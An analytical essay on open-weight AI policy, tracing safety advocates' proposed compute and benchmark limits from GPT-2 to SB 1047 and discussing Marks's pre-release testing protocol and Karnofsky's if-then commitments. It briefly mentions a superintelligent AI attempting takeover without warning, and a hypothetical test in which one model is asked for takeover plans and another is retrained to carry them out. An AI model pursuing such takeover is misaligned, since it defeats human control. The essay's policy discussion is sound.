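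An endorsement can be substantive even if it serves the endorser's own interests, because others can rely on it for as long as those interests last. An open-weight advocate might even prefer an endorser with a stake in open models, who has a reason not to withdraw the endorsement. But researchers have a stake only in the models they use. If those are mostly small, self-interest gives researchers no reason to defend the next model of Kimi K3's size, which is the kind that open-weight developers are most likely to have to fight for.

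### Weak models and the distribution of power

Open-weight advocates who worry about concentrated power may want more than the endorsement offers, for reasons Howard (2023) gives in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He was criticising a proposal to make developers ensure that their most advanced models were safe. He argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, because it can be used for almost any purpose. A company that has to give such a guarantee will keep the full model to itself and sell access to a restricted service. People inside the company can retrain the model, study it and use it to build its successor, while people outside can only send it requests, so the gap between them grows with each generation. Letting outsiders download a weaker model does not close the gap, because the advantage comes from full access to the strongest one.

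Howard applied the same idea to the leading lab in a June 2026 post, which Willison (2026) reproduced. He wrote that if a lab believes AI development should slow down and also has the best model, it should stop using that model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. Howard does not want a slowdown himself. He complained that Anthropic was keeping its top model for its own frontier research while restricting what others could do with it.

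Amodei also doubts that open weights do much about the concentration of power, though he draws different conclusions. In August 2026 he replied on X to critics who had accused him of wanting Anthropic to control the industry. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he described AI as a technology whose structure tends to concentrate power. He blamed this on scaling laws, by which a model's performance improves as its developer spends more on building it, rather than on regulation. On Ma's account, he considered open-weight models a bit better but thought that they merely shift power to whoever has the most computing capacity. In Kahn's slightly more generous account, open models "only partly addressed" the problem because people still need computing power to train and run them. Amodei said he wanted rules that addressed the particular dangers of open-weight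 models but still allowed their release.

If Amodei is right that power follows chips, safety advocates accused of concentrating power cannot answer that charge very well by pointing to their acceptance of present open models. But the same reasoning applies to open models of any strength. Releasing the weights of the strongest model would not spread power very far either, so Howard would gain less from a release than he hopes.

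Kimi K3 is a fair test of his point, since it was near the frontier and few people could run it at home. Most people will therefore use it through a company that owns or rents the machines. According to Latent Space, the licence requires hosting companies with revenue above 20 million dollars a year to have a separate agreement with Moonshot. Users still have a choice of hosts, because Latent Space lists eleven companies and projects that offered the model on the day of its release. A user who dislikes one host's prices or rules can move to another, which a user of a closed model often cannot do.

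Howard's gap between downloadable models and the strongest ones may be wider than public comparisons suggest. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that some unreleased models at the leading labs are far more capable than those available to the public. If the report is accurate, an open model six months behind the best public model is even further behind the models that the labs use themselves.

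Weak models give people a more modest kind of independence. The signatories of the July letter recommend that organisations save frontier models for the problems that need them and run cheaper, specialised ones for everything else. A hospital that sorts its correspondence with an open model can keep its patients' records on its own machines and ignore a supplier's price rise, even if the model is far behind the frontier. The endorsement of present models gives this hospital almost everything it could ask for, but it gives Howard close to nothing. An advocate accused of concentrating power should probably say which of the two worries the endorsement is meant to address.

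### Models that become more capable after release

Critics of premise 4 can argue that the advocate gives something up by accepting a present model, even if doing so implies nothing about stronger systems. Amodei and the signatories of the letter agree that developers lose control of weights once they release them. An advocate who accepts a model based on today's tests therefore also accepts whatever people later do with it, such as retraining it on new data, connecting it to software tools, or using it together with a newer model.

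*Thoughts on open source AI* gives an example of the last possibility. A developer releases a model after testers find it harmless, even in combination with the best closed model available. A few months later a better closed model comes out, and the two together are dangerous. The testers made no mistake, since the better closed model did not exist when they ran their tests. The essay also raises the concern that testers may have no better tools than the users of a released model, who far outnumber them.

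It is uncertain how much capability people can add in these ways. The essay relies on imagined cases and offers no measurements of its own. It mentions an experiment in which a version of Llama 2, retrained on virology data, gave hackathon participants useful instructions for obtaining a dangerous influenza virus. But nobody can tell whether the model added any risk without knowing how participants would have done with only the internet. One commenter thought that better retraining and better supporting software might be enough for GPT-4 to make a lot of money from online crime, and put the chance of a sudden jump of this kind at perhaps 1 to 5%. That figure is a guess about a closed model, but the reasoning also applies to open ones.

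More recent measurements of ordinary programming suggest that add-ons can help or hurt. Latent Space describes a test in which a user ran DeepSeek V4 Flash with three coding tools. The work took about two minutes with one and eight with another, but the code quality was basically the same. The newsletter also relays a summary of a paper on agent skills, which add instructions for particular procedures. Across nearly 6,000 paired runs, the skills improved some results but also made the models fail many tasks they had solved without them. Neither study involved dangerous abilities or retraining, but they cast doubt on the idea that connecting a released model to more tools reliably makes it more capable.

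Alexander has a more general reason not to worry. He objected to OpenAI's original 2016 plan to publish its work because he assumed that anyone with the algorithms could become a frontier lab. He now thinks that people with an open-weight model can use it but not improve it. Taken literally, this is too strong, since retraining can make a model better at a particular task. But he is probably right that few users have the computing power to make it much more capable in general.

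Critics who call the endorsement empty also have a reply that does not depend on how large the gains are. Nobody can withdraw released weights, so opposing models that are already out would achieve nothing, and an advocate who accepts only "today's" models gives up nothing. Advocates who also undertake to accept future releases below the threshold do give something up, namely the chance to hold a new model back for a year and see what people do with similar ones. Conditional endorsement, as safety advocates usually state it, includes this undertaking and so can be a real concession.

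Advocates can reduce the risk by allowing for later gains when they test a model. *Thoughts on open source AI* proposes that before a developer releases a model, testers retrain it, connect it to tools and let it call on the best closed model. One commenter expected this to amount to a ban on new general-purpose open models, even ones far behind the frontier. The commenter argued that the possible harms are endless, that there are too many developers to check, and that nobody has an incentive to certify that a model is safe. The essay's answer was that the rule could apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Even so, the more an advocate allows for what people might do with a model after release, the fewer models the endorsement will cover.

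### Users, companies and coalitions

People who come to depend on open models will resist later limits on them. On 12 July 2026, Lambert complained that open models lacked a central economic champion and urged everyone outside the frontier labs to build a coalition. The open letter appeared twelve days later, and many of its signatories earn money from open models. Nine of the eleven companies and projects that offered Kimi K3 on its release day, including Baseten, Together AI and Dell, are on the list that Microsoft hosts. A government that stopped them from offering the next version would take away part of their existing business, and they could hire lobbyists to oppose it.

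An advocate who accepts early releases gives this constituency time to grow, and may regret it when a model above the threshold arrives. Lambert has the opposite fear, that small restrictions will lead to larger ones. He wrote that the executive order under discussion in July would probably have affected only Chinese models and government users, but that "this is how the dominoes start to fall". He urged open-weight developers to concede nothing on distillation. If he is right, a safety advocate who forgoes small restrictions gives up a way to get larger ones.

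But the coalition would probably have grown without any safety advocate's acceptance. Companies adopted open models because they were cheap and adaptable, and few probably asked first what Anthropic or a safety organisation thought of them. They organised in July because they feared a crackdown. If safety advocates had opposed every earlier release, the companies might only have had reason to organise sooner.

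### Whether an early fight is worth having

Greenblatt disagrees with people who would oppose releases while the models are still fairly harmless, in order to set a precedent for more dangerous ones. He argues that they would get into a big fight over a demand they may not much believe in, for a questionable and fairly small victory. They would also lose goodwill, because open models are popular with several important groups. He was discussing models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He expected that releasing them would kill many people but would reduce larger risks by enough to outweigh those deaths. He was unsure whether opposing open weights is productive at any level of capability. He would still press companies to keep their safety promises and to be honest about the dangers of their models. One reader replied that some people should call such releases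 a terrible idea in advance, so that they have credibility after things go wrong.

Alexander recommends much the same tactics. He doubts that open-weight AI is sustainable in the long run, but he would rather wait for this to become clear than push for a ban. He thinks the public hates preparing for a threat and then overreacts after it strikes. He also thinks that fighting the open-weight coalition before an attack would use up the safety movement's political capital and fail anyway. He would therefore state his prediction and leave governments to act after the first serious attack.

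He makes an exception for takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would try to give no warning. He expects a warning with biological weapons, because AI should make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and even a small attack would alarm the government. He acknowledges that such attacks are rare and progress is fast, so there might be no attempt between those two points, in which case his advice would be much less safe.

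If Greenblatt and Alexander are right about the politics, an advocate who accepts early releases has mostly avoided a losing battle. That supports the critic who says the endorsement gives up nothing. Alexander's own position supports the critic more than most, because he expects a disaster to bring about the ban he declines to campaign for. But he also thinks the open-weight side has a point about freedom and, given the possible benefits, deserves the chance to prove him wrong. A company planning its next open model would welcome that chance, even from someone who expects it to fail.

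## What safety advocates asked for between 2019 and 2024

Safety advocates often say they never wanted to restrict the open models people already use, only more dangerous future ones. If that is true of an advocate, endorsing present open models concedes nothing new. The endorsement means more from those who asked for limits that would have covered these models. Many advocates proposed numerical limits, so readers can check which models they would have covered.

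### GPT-2 and its staged release

An early public fight over withholding weights was about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, few enough to run on a laptop today, and could continue a short prompt for several passable paragraphs. OpenAI at first released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November, when it wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

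By November OpenAI had less reason to hold GPT-2 back, because two Brown University graduates had trained and published a copy of the same size in August. It is therefore hard to tell how much the evidence about misuse affected the decision to release it. Still, OpenAI had restricted the model, watched for harm and lifted the restriction within nine months. GPT-2 later became a standard model for teaching and research.

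The episode also shows why the meaning of "existing" matters. GPT-2 existed in February, but the public could not download the full model until November. Many later proposals likewise concerned the next release and had little to do with models people had already downloaded.

### The inventory of January 2024

In January 2024, the blogger 1a3orn listed organisations and people whose proposals would have stopped developers from releasing models that were in use by then. The list was meant to refute the claim that safety organisations had never tried to ban existing open models. Few of the proposals mentioned a ban. Most would have required a licence or imposed duties that no developer of an open model can carry out, such as recalling it.

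In June 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit best known for a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, answered a request for comment from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. According to the inventory, it proposed regulating any "powerful AI system", meaning one that took 10²³ operations to train (roughly as many as GPT-3), had 80 billion parameters, or scored above 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to physics. The organisation wanted to update the threshold for operations as algorithms improved. 1a3orn took this to mean lowering it, since better algorithms need less computing for the same ability.

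The Center for AI Safety gave its own readers a different impression. In its *AI Safety Newsletter #12*, it supported licensing and wrote that startups and open-source developers "would likely be unaffected" because current proposals required licences only for a handful of frontier systems such as GPT-4 and Google's PaLM. The same issue linked to news that a team in Abu Dhabi had built the world's best open-source language model. That model, Falcon 40B, was already over the limit of 10²³ operations.

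The Center for AI Policy (2023), a separate lobbying group in Washington, launched that June and wanted a federal authority to license frontier AI. A model counted as frontier AI if it met any one of several criteria, including a score of 70% on MMLU or training on more than a trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. When the group announced itself in August on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, critics immediately pointed out that the token criterion covered nearly all of Meta's Llama models. One had found 3,276 models on Hugging Face by searching for Llama 2 and expected the government to have to review every one. Another noted that dozens of retrained versions of Llama 2 already scored above 70% and called them "laughably far from threats".

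During the discussion, 1a3orn asked how the group had settled on 70%. A representative answered that Llama 2, then the best open model, scored 68.9%. The group had set its limit just above that because regulating anything weaker seemed relatively unimportant when people could use Llama 2 instead. The representative thought that probably no current model could cause a catastrophe, but that someone might plausibly build a dangerous system on top of a stronger one. Newer open models would probably come out before any law passed, and the group could then raise the limit. Carol, the imaginary advocate, would have reasoned in much the same way.

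In response, the Center for AI Policy dropped the criterion on tokens and reworded a claim about how few developers its proposal would affect. The representative, who labelled some of these replies as personal opinions, also promised to exempt existing open models, agreeing that nobody could put them "back in the box". Developers of the weaker regulated models would eventually have to report to the authority but would not need a licence, and clearly harmless models would get a fast-track exemption.

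That promise is largely enough to rebut the charge that the group wanted to ban Llama 2. It is less clear from the promise what people could have kept doing with the model, since the representative accepted that the rules would affect those who built on the labs' models. Somebody who retrained Llama 2 a year later and pushed its score past 70% might have needed permission, or at least an exemption.

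By January 2024, according to the inventory, the group had come to propose barring developers from releasing the weights of models above 3×10²⁴ operations or 85% on MMLU. It published model legislation that April. A revised bill in April 2025 relied more on private auditors, whose work a small government office would check before a developer could deploy a model. In a 2025 appeal for donations, the group's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that it wanted narrow laws for only the most advanced general-purpose systems. Congress had not passed the group's bill, and without donations the group would have to close within 30 days.

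The Future Society, a think tank working on AI rules in Europe and the United States, proposed a regulated tier for models that took between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations to train or scored between 68% and 88% on MMLU. Llama 2 met both criteria, though it cleared the MMLU minimum by less than a point. Developers in this tier would have had to monitor their models continuously and be able to withdraw them after release, which nobody can do with published weights. The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, instead put its heaviest duties on models above 10²⁵ operations.

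Jeffrey Ladish, who heads Palisade Research, a group that demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers, wanted to prevent the release of Llama 2. "We need government action on this asap", he wrote. According to the inventory, he thought the release was more likely to cause over a billion dollars in damage than under a million. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. A commenter on the LessWrong thread wrote that its most popular version had been downloaded more than 500,000 times within weeks. Nobody has shown that it did damage close to the scale Ladish feared.

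PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to developing the most powerful systems, wanted to require government approval for training runs above a certain size and gave a billion parameters as an example. The largest version of GPT-2 would have needed approval at that threshold. The chief executive of SaferAI said he was fine with open models up to roughly the level of the first Llama, although Llama 2 was already out by then.

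Scott Alexander remarked in Astral Codex Ten that such proposals hit open weights as collateral damage. That fits the Center for AI Safety, which seems not to have noticed how much its numbers covered, but not Ladish or the Center for AI Policy, whose representative said outright that the aim was to keep the best open model from getting better.

### Which models the limits would have covered

Researchers estimate the amount of computation used in training by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to produce a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

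Meta trained the largest Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ operations

This is more than eight times the limit that the Center for AI Safety proposed and a little over a quarter of the Center for AI Policy's later one. Falcon 180B, which the Abu Dhabi team released in September 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8×10²⁴ operations. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 after training it on 15.6 trillion tokens, took 3.8×10²⁵. Of two older models, Falcon 40B took 2.4×10²³, and BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that an international group of researchers released in 2022, took about 3.9×10²³.

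| Date | Proposer | Limit | Open models then existing that it would have covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2023 | Jeffrey Ladish | No release of Llama 2 | None, since Llama 2 was not yet out |
| June 2023 | Center for AI Safety | 10²³ operations, 80 billion parameters or 70% on MMLU | BLOOM, Falcon 40B |
| August 2023 | Center for AI Policy | 70% on MMLU, or a trillion tokens (soon dropped) | Dozens of retrained Llama 2 models; by tokens, Llama 2 itself (exemption promised) |
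| 2023 | The Future Society | 10²³ to 10²⁶ operations, or 68% to 88% on MMLU | BLOOM, Falcon 40B, Llama 2 70B |
| By January 2024 | PauseAI | Approval for training runs above, for example, a billion parameters | The largest GPT-2 and almost every well-known open language model since, had the rule applied when they were trained |
| By January 2024 | Center for AI Policy | 3×10²⁴ operations or 85% on MMLU | Falcon 180B |
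| 2024 | California's SB 1047, as amended | 10²⁶ operations and a training cost of 100 million dollars | None |

The inventory's use of Llama 2 as an example is slightly unfair to the Center for AI Safety, because Meta released that model a month after the organisation submitted its proposal. But BLOOM and Falcon 40B were available at the time, so the criticism still holds with those models as examples.

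In January 2024, the Center for AI Policy's later limit covered only one prominent open model, and 1a3orn acknowledged that an American law might not have affected its developers in Abu Dhabi. But if the limit had become law that month, Meta could not have released the weights of two of its models that year. Training the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in April, took about twice the permitted number of operations. Llama 3.1 405B took more than twelve times the permitted number and also scored above 85% on MMLU.

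Advocates have a reason to propose limits low enough to cover harmless models. One commenter on the LessWrong thread supposed that a model becomes dangerous at 10²⁷ operations with today's algorithms. If algorithms become twice as efficient every year, a developer will need only about 10²⁴ operations to get the same ability in ten years. A fixed limit that will still work in ten years must therefore be near 10²⁴ now, which covers models that are nowhere near dangerous. The commenter preferred a limit that starts higher and falls each year, but this too would eventually affect most people working with such models.

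### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024, and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm was one of its sponsors. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts how the definition of a "covered model" changed between versions of the bill. The original definition included models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any that could be expected to perform about as well. The second criterion worried open-weight developers because it could have reached much cheaper models as algorithms improved. The amended definition dropped it and required that a model cost more than $100 million to train, in addition to using more than 10²⁶ operations.

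Some supporters admitted that compute is a crude measure of danger. Anthony Aguirre, director of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that backed the bill, told reporters that compute was more or less the best measure available, according to KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*. The bill would have required developers of covered models to test them and take precautions against their use in mass-casualty weapons or in cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage.

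Supporters said that no existing model was covered. This was true of open models, since even Llama 3.1 405B used only 38% of the operations required for coverage. Opponents replied that later models would be covered. In a joint letter, Mozilla (2024), EleutherAI and Hugging Face predicted that startups, researchers and universities would soon pass the limit as computing advanced. They asked lawmakers to require the regulator to update its criteria regularly and relax them as models proved not to cause critical harm.

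The cost requirement weakens part of that reply. If 10²⁶ operations cost exactly $100 million and prices then halved, a developer could use twice as many operations before the bill applied. The bill was therefore unlikely to cover a university soon, but it might have covered Meta, and many of the startups and universities that objected were building on models that Meta gave away.

An early version of Wiener's bill required developers to be able to shut a covered model down completely, even though they cannot shut down copies on other people's machines. Wiener amended the bill so that the duty applied only to copies in the developer's control. The amendment dropped the requirement for complete shutdown, which The Future Society had wanted to make a condition of release a year earlier.

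Developers of open models still had reason to worry about being held responsible for what others did with their weights. Reason's *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation* noted that the bill counted unmodified copies, retrained copies and copies combined with other software as derivatives, and argued that companies would keep their models closed to avoid lawsuits. Wiener had offered to release the original developer from liability once someone else had retrained a model using more than 25% of the original computing power. Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, showed how little this would help, using the example of Dolphin, a retrained version of the Chinese model Qwen 2. The retraining took about 0.03% of the original training time, yet Dolphin gave completely different answers on Taiwan and the detention of Uyghurs. Under the 25% rule, Qwen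 2's developer would have remained responsible for those answers.

Howard also argued that the bill, read literally, covered almost no large models. It defined a model as something whose outputs can influence its surroundings, but a model that has only completed its main training just predicts missing words. He thought that if lawmakers fixed the definition, they would block every large open model. He later learned from a legislative committee that the drafters had meant the definition to cover whole systems. He wanted the law to regulate those systems, the products people build with the weights, and leave the release of weights alone.

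Lawmakers softened the bill again in August. They required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, and they dropped the planned new regulatory division. The legislature passed the bill at the end of the month, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. In July, the NTIA had advised the federal government against immediately restricting the weights of the largest models. California later passed a different law on frontier models, SB 53. Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* lists it as one of three such state laws.

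### Advocates who had accepted weaker models all along

Other people who wanted strict rules for powerful AI had already made an exception for weaker open models. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders published "Governance of superintelligence", which proposed an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect the most advanced AI projects. They wrote that companies and open-source projects should be allowed to develop models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits.

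Dario Amodei testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, a week after Meta released Llama 2. He said that the open models released so far carried relatively limited risks and that he was not sure he objected to them, but that open models were heading down a very dangerous path as they grew. He was thinking of biological risks from frontier models within two or three years. In July 2026, after that period had passed, he published a post calling open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. By then he was asking for tests to decide which open models were too risky.

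*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) gave the fullest academic statement of the position. It found that open-sourcing had so far brought substantial net benefits in most software and AI development, and that AI had arguably not yet crossed a critical threshold for the most extreme risks. It argued that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to release, "at least initially", but might become safe to release later as society's defences improved. It also recommended that, before releasing a model, developers test how people might retrain it for harm.

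Several of these researchers worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In its *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, from the same year, GovAI asked for regulation of models trained with substantially more computing than any model to date, which excluded every existing model, open or closed. Samuel Hammond proposed a similar cutoff in the Foundation for American Innovation's *NTIA Comment on AI Accountability Policy*, a response to the same request that the Center for AI Safety had answered. He wanted audits and licences only for the most powerful systems, especially those that nobody had built yet.

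The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley (MIRI 2024) is a harder case. It is among the organisations most worried about losing control of AI, yet it told the NTIA that current systems probably posed no such risk, and it wanted the government to set a precedent for future ones. An organisation with these views can accept that today's models are harmless and still want rules in place before dangerous ones arrive.

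None of these people changed position by later endorsing weaker open models, although OpenAI had been stricter for most of 2019. Amodei, who worked there at the time and co-authored the GPT-2 paper, has been fairly consistent on this point since at least 2023.

### Did advocates give ground?

There is some evidence that advocates who had asked for low limits later made a real concession. In June 2023, the Center for AI Safety proposed a limit of about a quarter of the computing used for BLOOM. A year later, the bill its lobbying arm sponsored set the limit at 2.6 times the computing used for Llama 3.1 405B. The limit rose a thousandfold, while the computing used for the largest open models grew roughly a hundredfold from BLOOM to Llama 3.1. If the organisation had only accepted each model after its release, its limit would have risen about as fast as the models' computing did.

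A bill is a compromise, though, and its sponsors may have wanted something stricter. The organisation may also have set its first limit by mistake. PaLM, one of the two systems its newsletter gave as examples, took about 2.5×10²⁴ operations to train, or 25 times that limit. If the first limit was a mistake, the higher limit in SB 1047 corrected it, and nobody at the organisation had to change their mind about Falcon 40B. The higher limit still gave developers of open models something they needed, because the lower one would have restricted them whether or not it was intended.

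The Center for AI Policy fits the less flattering account, in which advocates accept only what they can no longer stop. It set its first limit just above the best open model, expected to raise that limit when a better open model came out, and exempted existing models because nobody could recall them. Its later limit of 85% on MMLU left open developers room to improve. But a model that exceeded either limit was in the restricted category, and Falcon 180B had already exceeded the computing limit.

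Not all advocates raised their proposed thresholds above the level of existing open models. ControlAI, another advocacy group, later proposed requiring a licence for training runs above 10²⁵ operations. That was a hundred times the lowest limits proposed in 2023, but Llama 3.1 405B would still have needed a licence. The Future of Life Institute supported SB 1047 and also asked Congress in 2024 to license the most advanced systems. Under its plan, developers would have to prove that a model was suitable for release, and auditors could prohibit the release if they found a significant unresolved risk.

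It is hard to find an advocate in these years who justified raising a limit by citing the harmless record of an earlier release. Limits mostly rose after criticism, after a new release or during negotiations over a bill. Critics did persuade the Center for AI Policy to drop its criterion on tokens, which gives that concession some substance, but their argument was about how many models the criterion covered. A startup that built its product on a retrained Llama 2 in 2023 would have had good reason to welcome the Center's acceptance of such models. It would have learned nothing new from Amodei's, since he had said much the same to the Senate in the month Llama 2 came out.

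## The argument that the endorsement binds advocates to evidence

A startup that learned nothing new from Amodei could still hold him to what he had said. He accepted certain open models because they lacked dangerous capabilities, and that reason may also cover models that nobody has built yet. Someone who thinks the endorsement is substantive can argue as follows:

1. Advocates who endorse present open models have a reason, which is that the evidence shows no serious added risk.
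2. A reason applies to every case that fits it.
3. Some future models, including some stronger than today's, will fit this one.
4. So the advocates must accept those models too, and must move their limit when the evidence changes.

Dave, the imaginary advocate who opposes only models that someone has shown to be dangerous, has bound himself to evidence. Some real advocates state their reason in general terms from the start. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Canadian parliamentarians that "we should open source all the ones we can that don't impose those risks", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The risks he meant included a model helping someone build an unprecedentedly powerful bioweapon. He named no date or particular model, so a developer could still quote him in 2030 to defend releasing a model that doesn't pose those risks.

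An advocate can agree that the reasons for endorsing present models apply generally and still oppose a new model's release, because other reasons may outweigh them. A council that lets a café put tables outside because the street is wide should let the next café do the same, unless its tables would block a fire exit. Similarly, an advocate might accept that a new model adds no serious risk of bioweapons but oppose its release because the files would reveal a training method that only one company knows. One such objection is reasonable, but if the advocate finds a new one every time a model passes its tests, the original reason had little influence on their position.

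### Weak, behind or tested

In 2023, an advocate could have accepted open models because they were weak, because they trailed the best closed ones, or because nobody had found them to be very dangerous. Only the last of these reasons is a finding about risk.

Beren (2023), in *Open source AI has been vital for alignment*, argued against the common view among alignment researchers that releasing models does net harm. He said at the top of the post that his opinion depended on open models continuing to trail the leading labs by a significant margin. This reason is general, but it is only loosely tied to how dangerous a model is. Beren could accept open models far stronger than any in 2023 if the leading labs had advanced quickly enough. If the labs stopped advancing and open developers caught up, his reason would no longer apply, even if no model had become more dangerous than the ones he already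 accepted.

Beren at least told his readers what would change his mind. Most people who endorse open models do not, so an open-weight developer may assume that evidence of safety persuaded an advocate who in fact supports current models only because they are weak. The developer will find this out when a strong model passes its safety tests and the advocate still opposes its release.

### The camelidAI protocol

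*Thoughts on open source AI*, which also warns about models becoming dangerous after release, contains the fullest attempt to build a policy on evidence. LessWrong's *Open Source AI* index lists Sam Marks as the essay's author and 3 November 2023 as its date.

Marks borrowed his idea from cryptography. He wanted developers to handle a capable AI model much as Google handled its successful attack on SHA-1, a widely used method of checking that nobody has altered a file. Google announced the flaw without enough detail for others to repeat the attack at once. People then had 90 days to stop using SHA-1 before Google could publish the code.

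Marks imagines a company, Mesa, that has trained a model called camelidAI and wants to release its weights. A more capable closed model, GPT-SoTA, already exists and behaves well.

Before the release, testers evaluate camelidAI for serious new harms. They need at least the tools that its users will have, so they retrain it and connect it to GPT-SoTA. They might ask GPT-SoTA for a long list of plans for taking over the world and then retrain camelidAI to carry out the steps. Suppose they find two dangers. The model can write personalized fraudulent emails as well as a human expert can, but to many more people. It can also teach a layperson to make a new pathogen, and it knows which DNA suppliers do not check their customers.

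The testers then disclose these abilities to the government, an independent monitor or the people who would be affected. Marks had not decided which, and he put question marks in place of the names.

Next, society adapts its defences. Someone makes a free tool that reliably detects emails as good as camelidAI's. The authorities shut down the DNA suppliers that do not screen their orders, or force them to screen with GPT-SoTA. Marks thinks people should do all this even if Mesa keeps its model private, since somebody might release a similar model illegally.

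Mesa may release camelidAI once somebody has certified that society can withstand it. If Mesa releases it earlier, others treat Mesa as a bad actor, and Mesa may have to pay for the harm the model causes.

Marks applied the protocol to two extreme cases. He thought Llama 2 probably made no serious new harm possible, so Meta could release it without anyone needing to adapt. He then imagined that camelidAI could discover a trick for turning rocks and air into a black hole. If nobody could defend against that, Mesa could never release the model, and he hoped that even strong supporters of open source would agree.

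The adaptation period has no deadline, unlike Google's 90 days. If a defence takes ten years to build, Mesa must wait ten years. Marks saw that others might then delay building defences and suggested fining companies that did. One reader had the opposite worry, that Mesa would announce a four-year biodefence plan and demand to release the model after four years, whether or not the defences existed.

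Supporters of the protocol commit to more than accepting weak models, because its limit depends on society's defences as well as on what a model can do. Marks thought many people worried about AI overlooked this when they concluded that nobody should ever release a model capable enough to be catastrophic in everyone's hands today, since the world will have changed by the time somebody tries. He doubted that releasing the weights of GPT-5 would be a catastrophic risk in 2100, when people might be colonising Mars with the help of a superintelligence that does what they intend. An advocate who adopts the protocol and opposes camelidAI this year has agreed to accept it once the email filters and DNA checks are in place, whereas Carol, who objects to anything stronger than today's best open model, has made no such commitment.

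### A policy for two forecasts

Marks claimed that his protocol gives each side what it wants if that side is right about the future. Many supporters of open source expect dangerous capabilities to arrive slowly. If they are right, models will keep passing the protocol's tests, and it will amount to "evaluate, then open source". If safety advocates are right, the tests will find serious dangers within a few years, and developers will have to hold back their models until defences exist.

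He also thought the second outcome might last a very long time. He considered it a reasonable guess that the best models would soon be able to cause major catastrophes if developers released them, and that people would not be able to build the defences until after a period of explosive AI progress. In that case, he wrote, the protocol "basically boils down to a ban on open source AI with extra steps". This is the most serious objection to the premise that the advocates' reason for endorsing present models will also apply to some future ones, because if it applies to none, their commitment will never require them to accept a future model.

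The policy might also stop models that are not dangerous. The commenter who expected it to block even models far behind the frontier did not think closed models could pass either. Another reader pointed out that a developer might need lawyers and a lot of paperwork to argue that its tests showed a release to be safe, which Meta could afford but a small team could not. Limiting the rule to large training runs, as Marks suggested, would exempt small teams, but it would still stop a large developer from releasing a harmless model that it could not prove was safe.

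The open-source side can be right about the danger and still not get what it wants if the tests are poor. It may also oppose the restrictions even if it is wrong about the danger. Someone who fears concentrated power as much as Howard does might prefer some danger from open models to having a few companies control the only strong ones. Marks's bargain works best between people who disagree about what will happen but would want the same thing if they agreed.

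The protocol also relies on closed models for early warning. Marks imagined that open models would stay two years behind, and he noted that Llama 2 was slightly worse than GPT-3.5, which had come out 20 months earlier. UK AISI estimated in June 2026 that the lag may be only five to seven months, which leaves little time to reform the DNA trade. Marks conceded that if open models overtook closed ones, the protocol would become a ban on any open model that could do serious new harm and could not also reliably prevent it.

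### Karnofsky's if-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) set out a similar policy in a form that companies and regulators could adopt. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place and will delay the model if they are not ready. Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea in 2023, disclosed in the paper that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

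His main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The "if" part, which he calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests a substantial chance might mean more than 10%. The person would have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If a model has this ability, its developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

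Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model, so Karnofsky saw a case for a further rule that nobody may release the weights of a model with this capability. He did not insist on it. He thought some risks might justify tighter protection of closed models but not a ban on releasing open ones, because open models have especially large benefits.

Testers cannot run the ideal test of whether a model has crossed the tripwire, which would be to recruit people like the one described, give half of them the model and see how many produced a weapon. They could give volunteers comparable laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, but that is slow and expensive. In 2024, most testers instead asked models questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to be able to replace an expert adviser, but doing well does not establish that it can. Karnofsky therefore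 allowed for a buffer, so that the protections apply when a model seems close to the tripwire. As a result, a developer may have to withhold an open model that has not crossed it.

Like Marks, Karnofsky presented his proposal as a compromise. People who expect the capability soon would get protections soon, while people who expect it late or never would have to accept little more than some testing. Developers of open models had also shown interest. Meta, Mistral and xAI were among 16 companies that had promised to publish such safety frameworks, and Meta representatives had said the company was working on "no-go lines" for releases.

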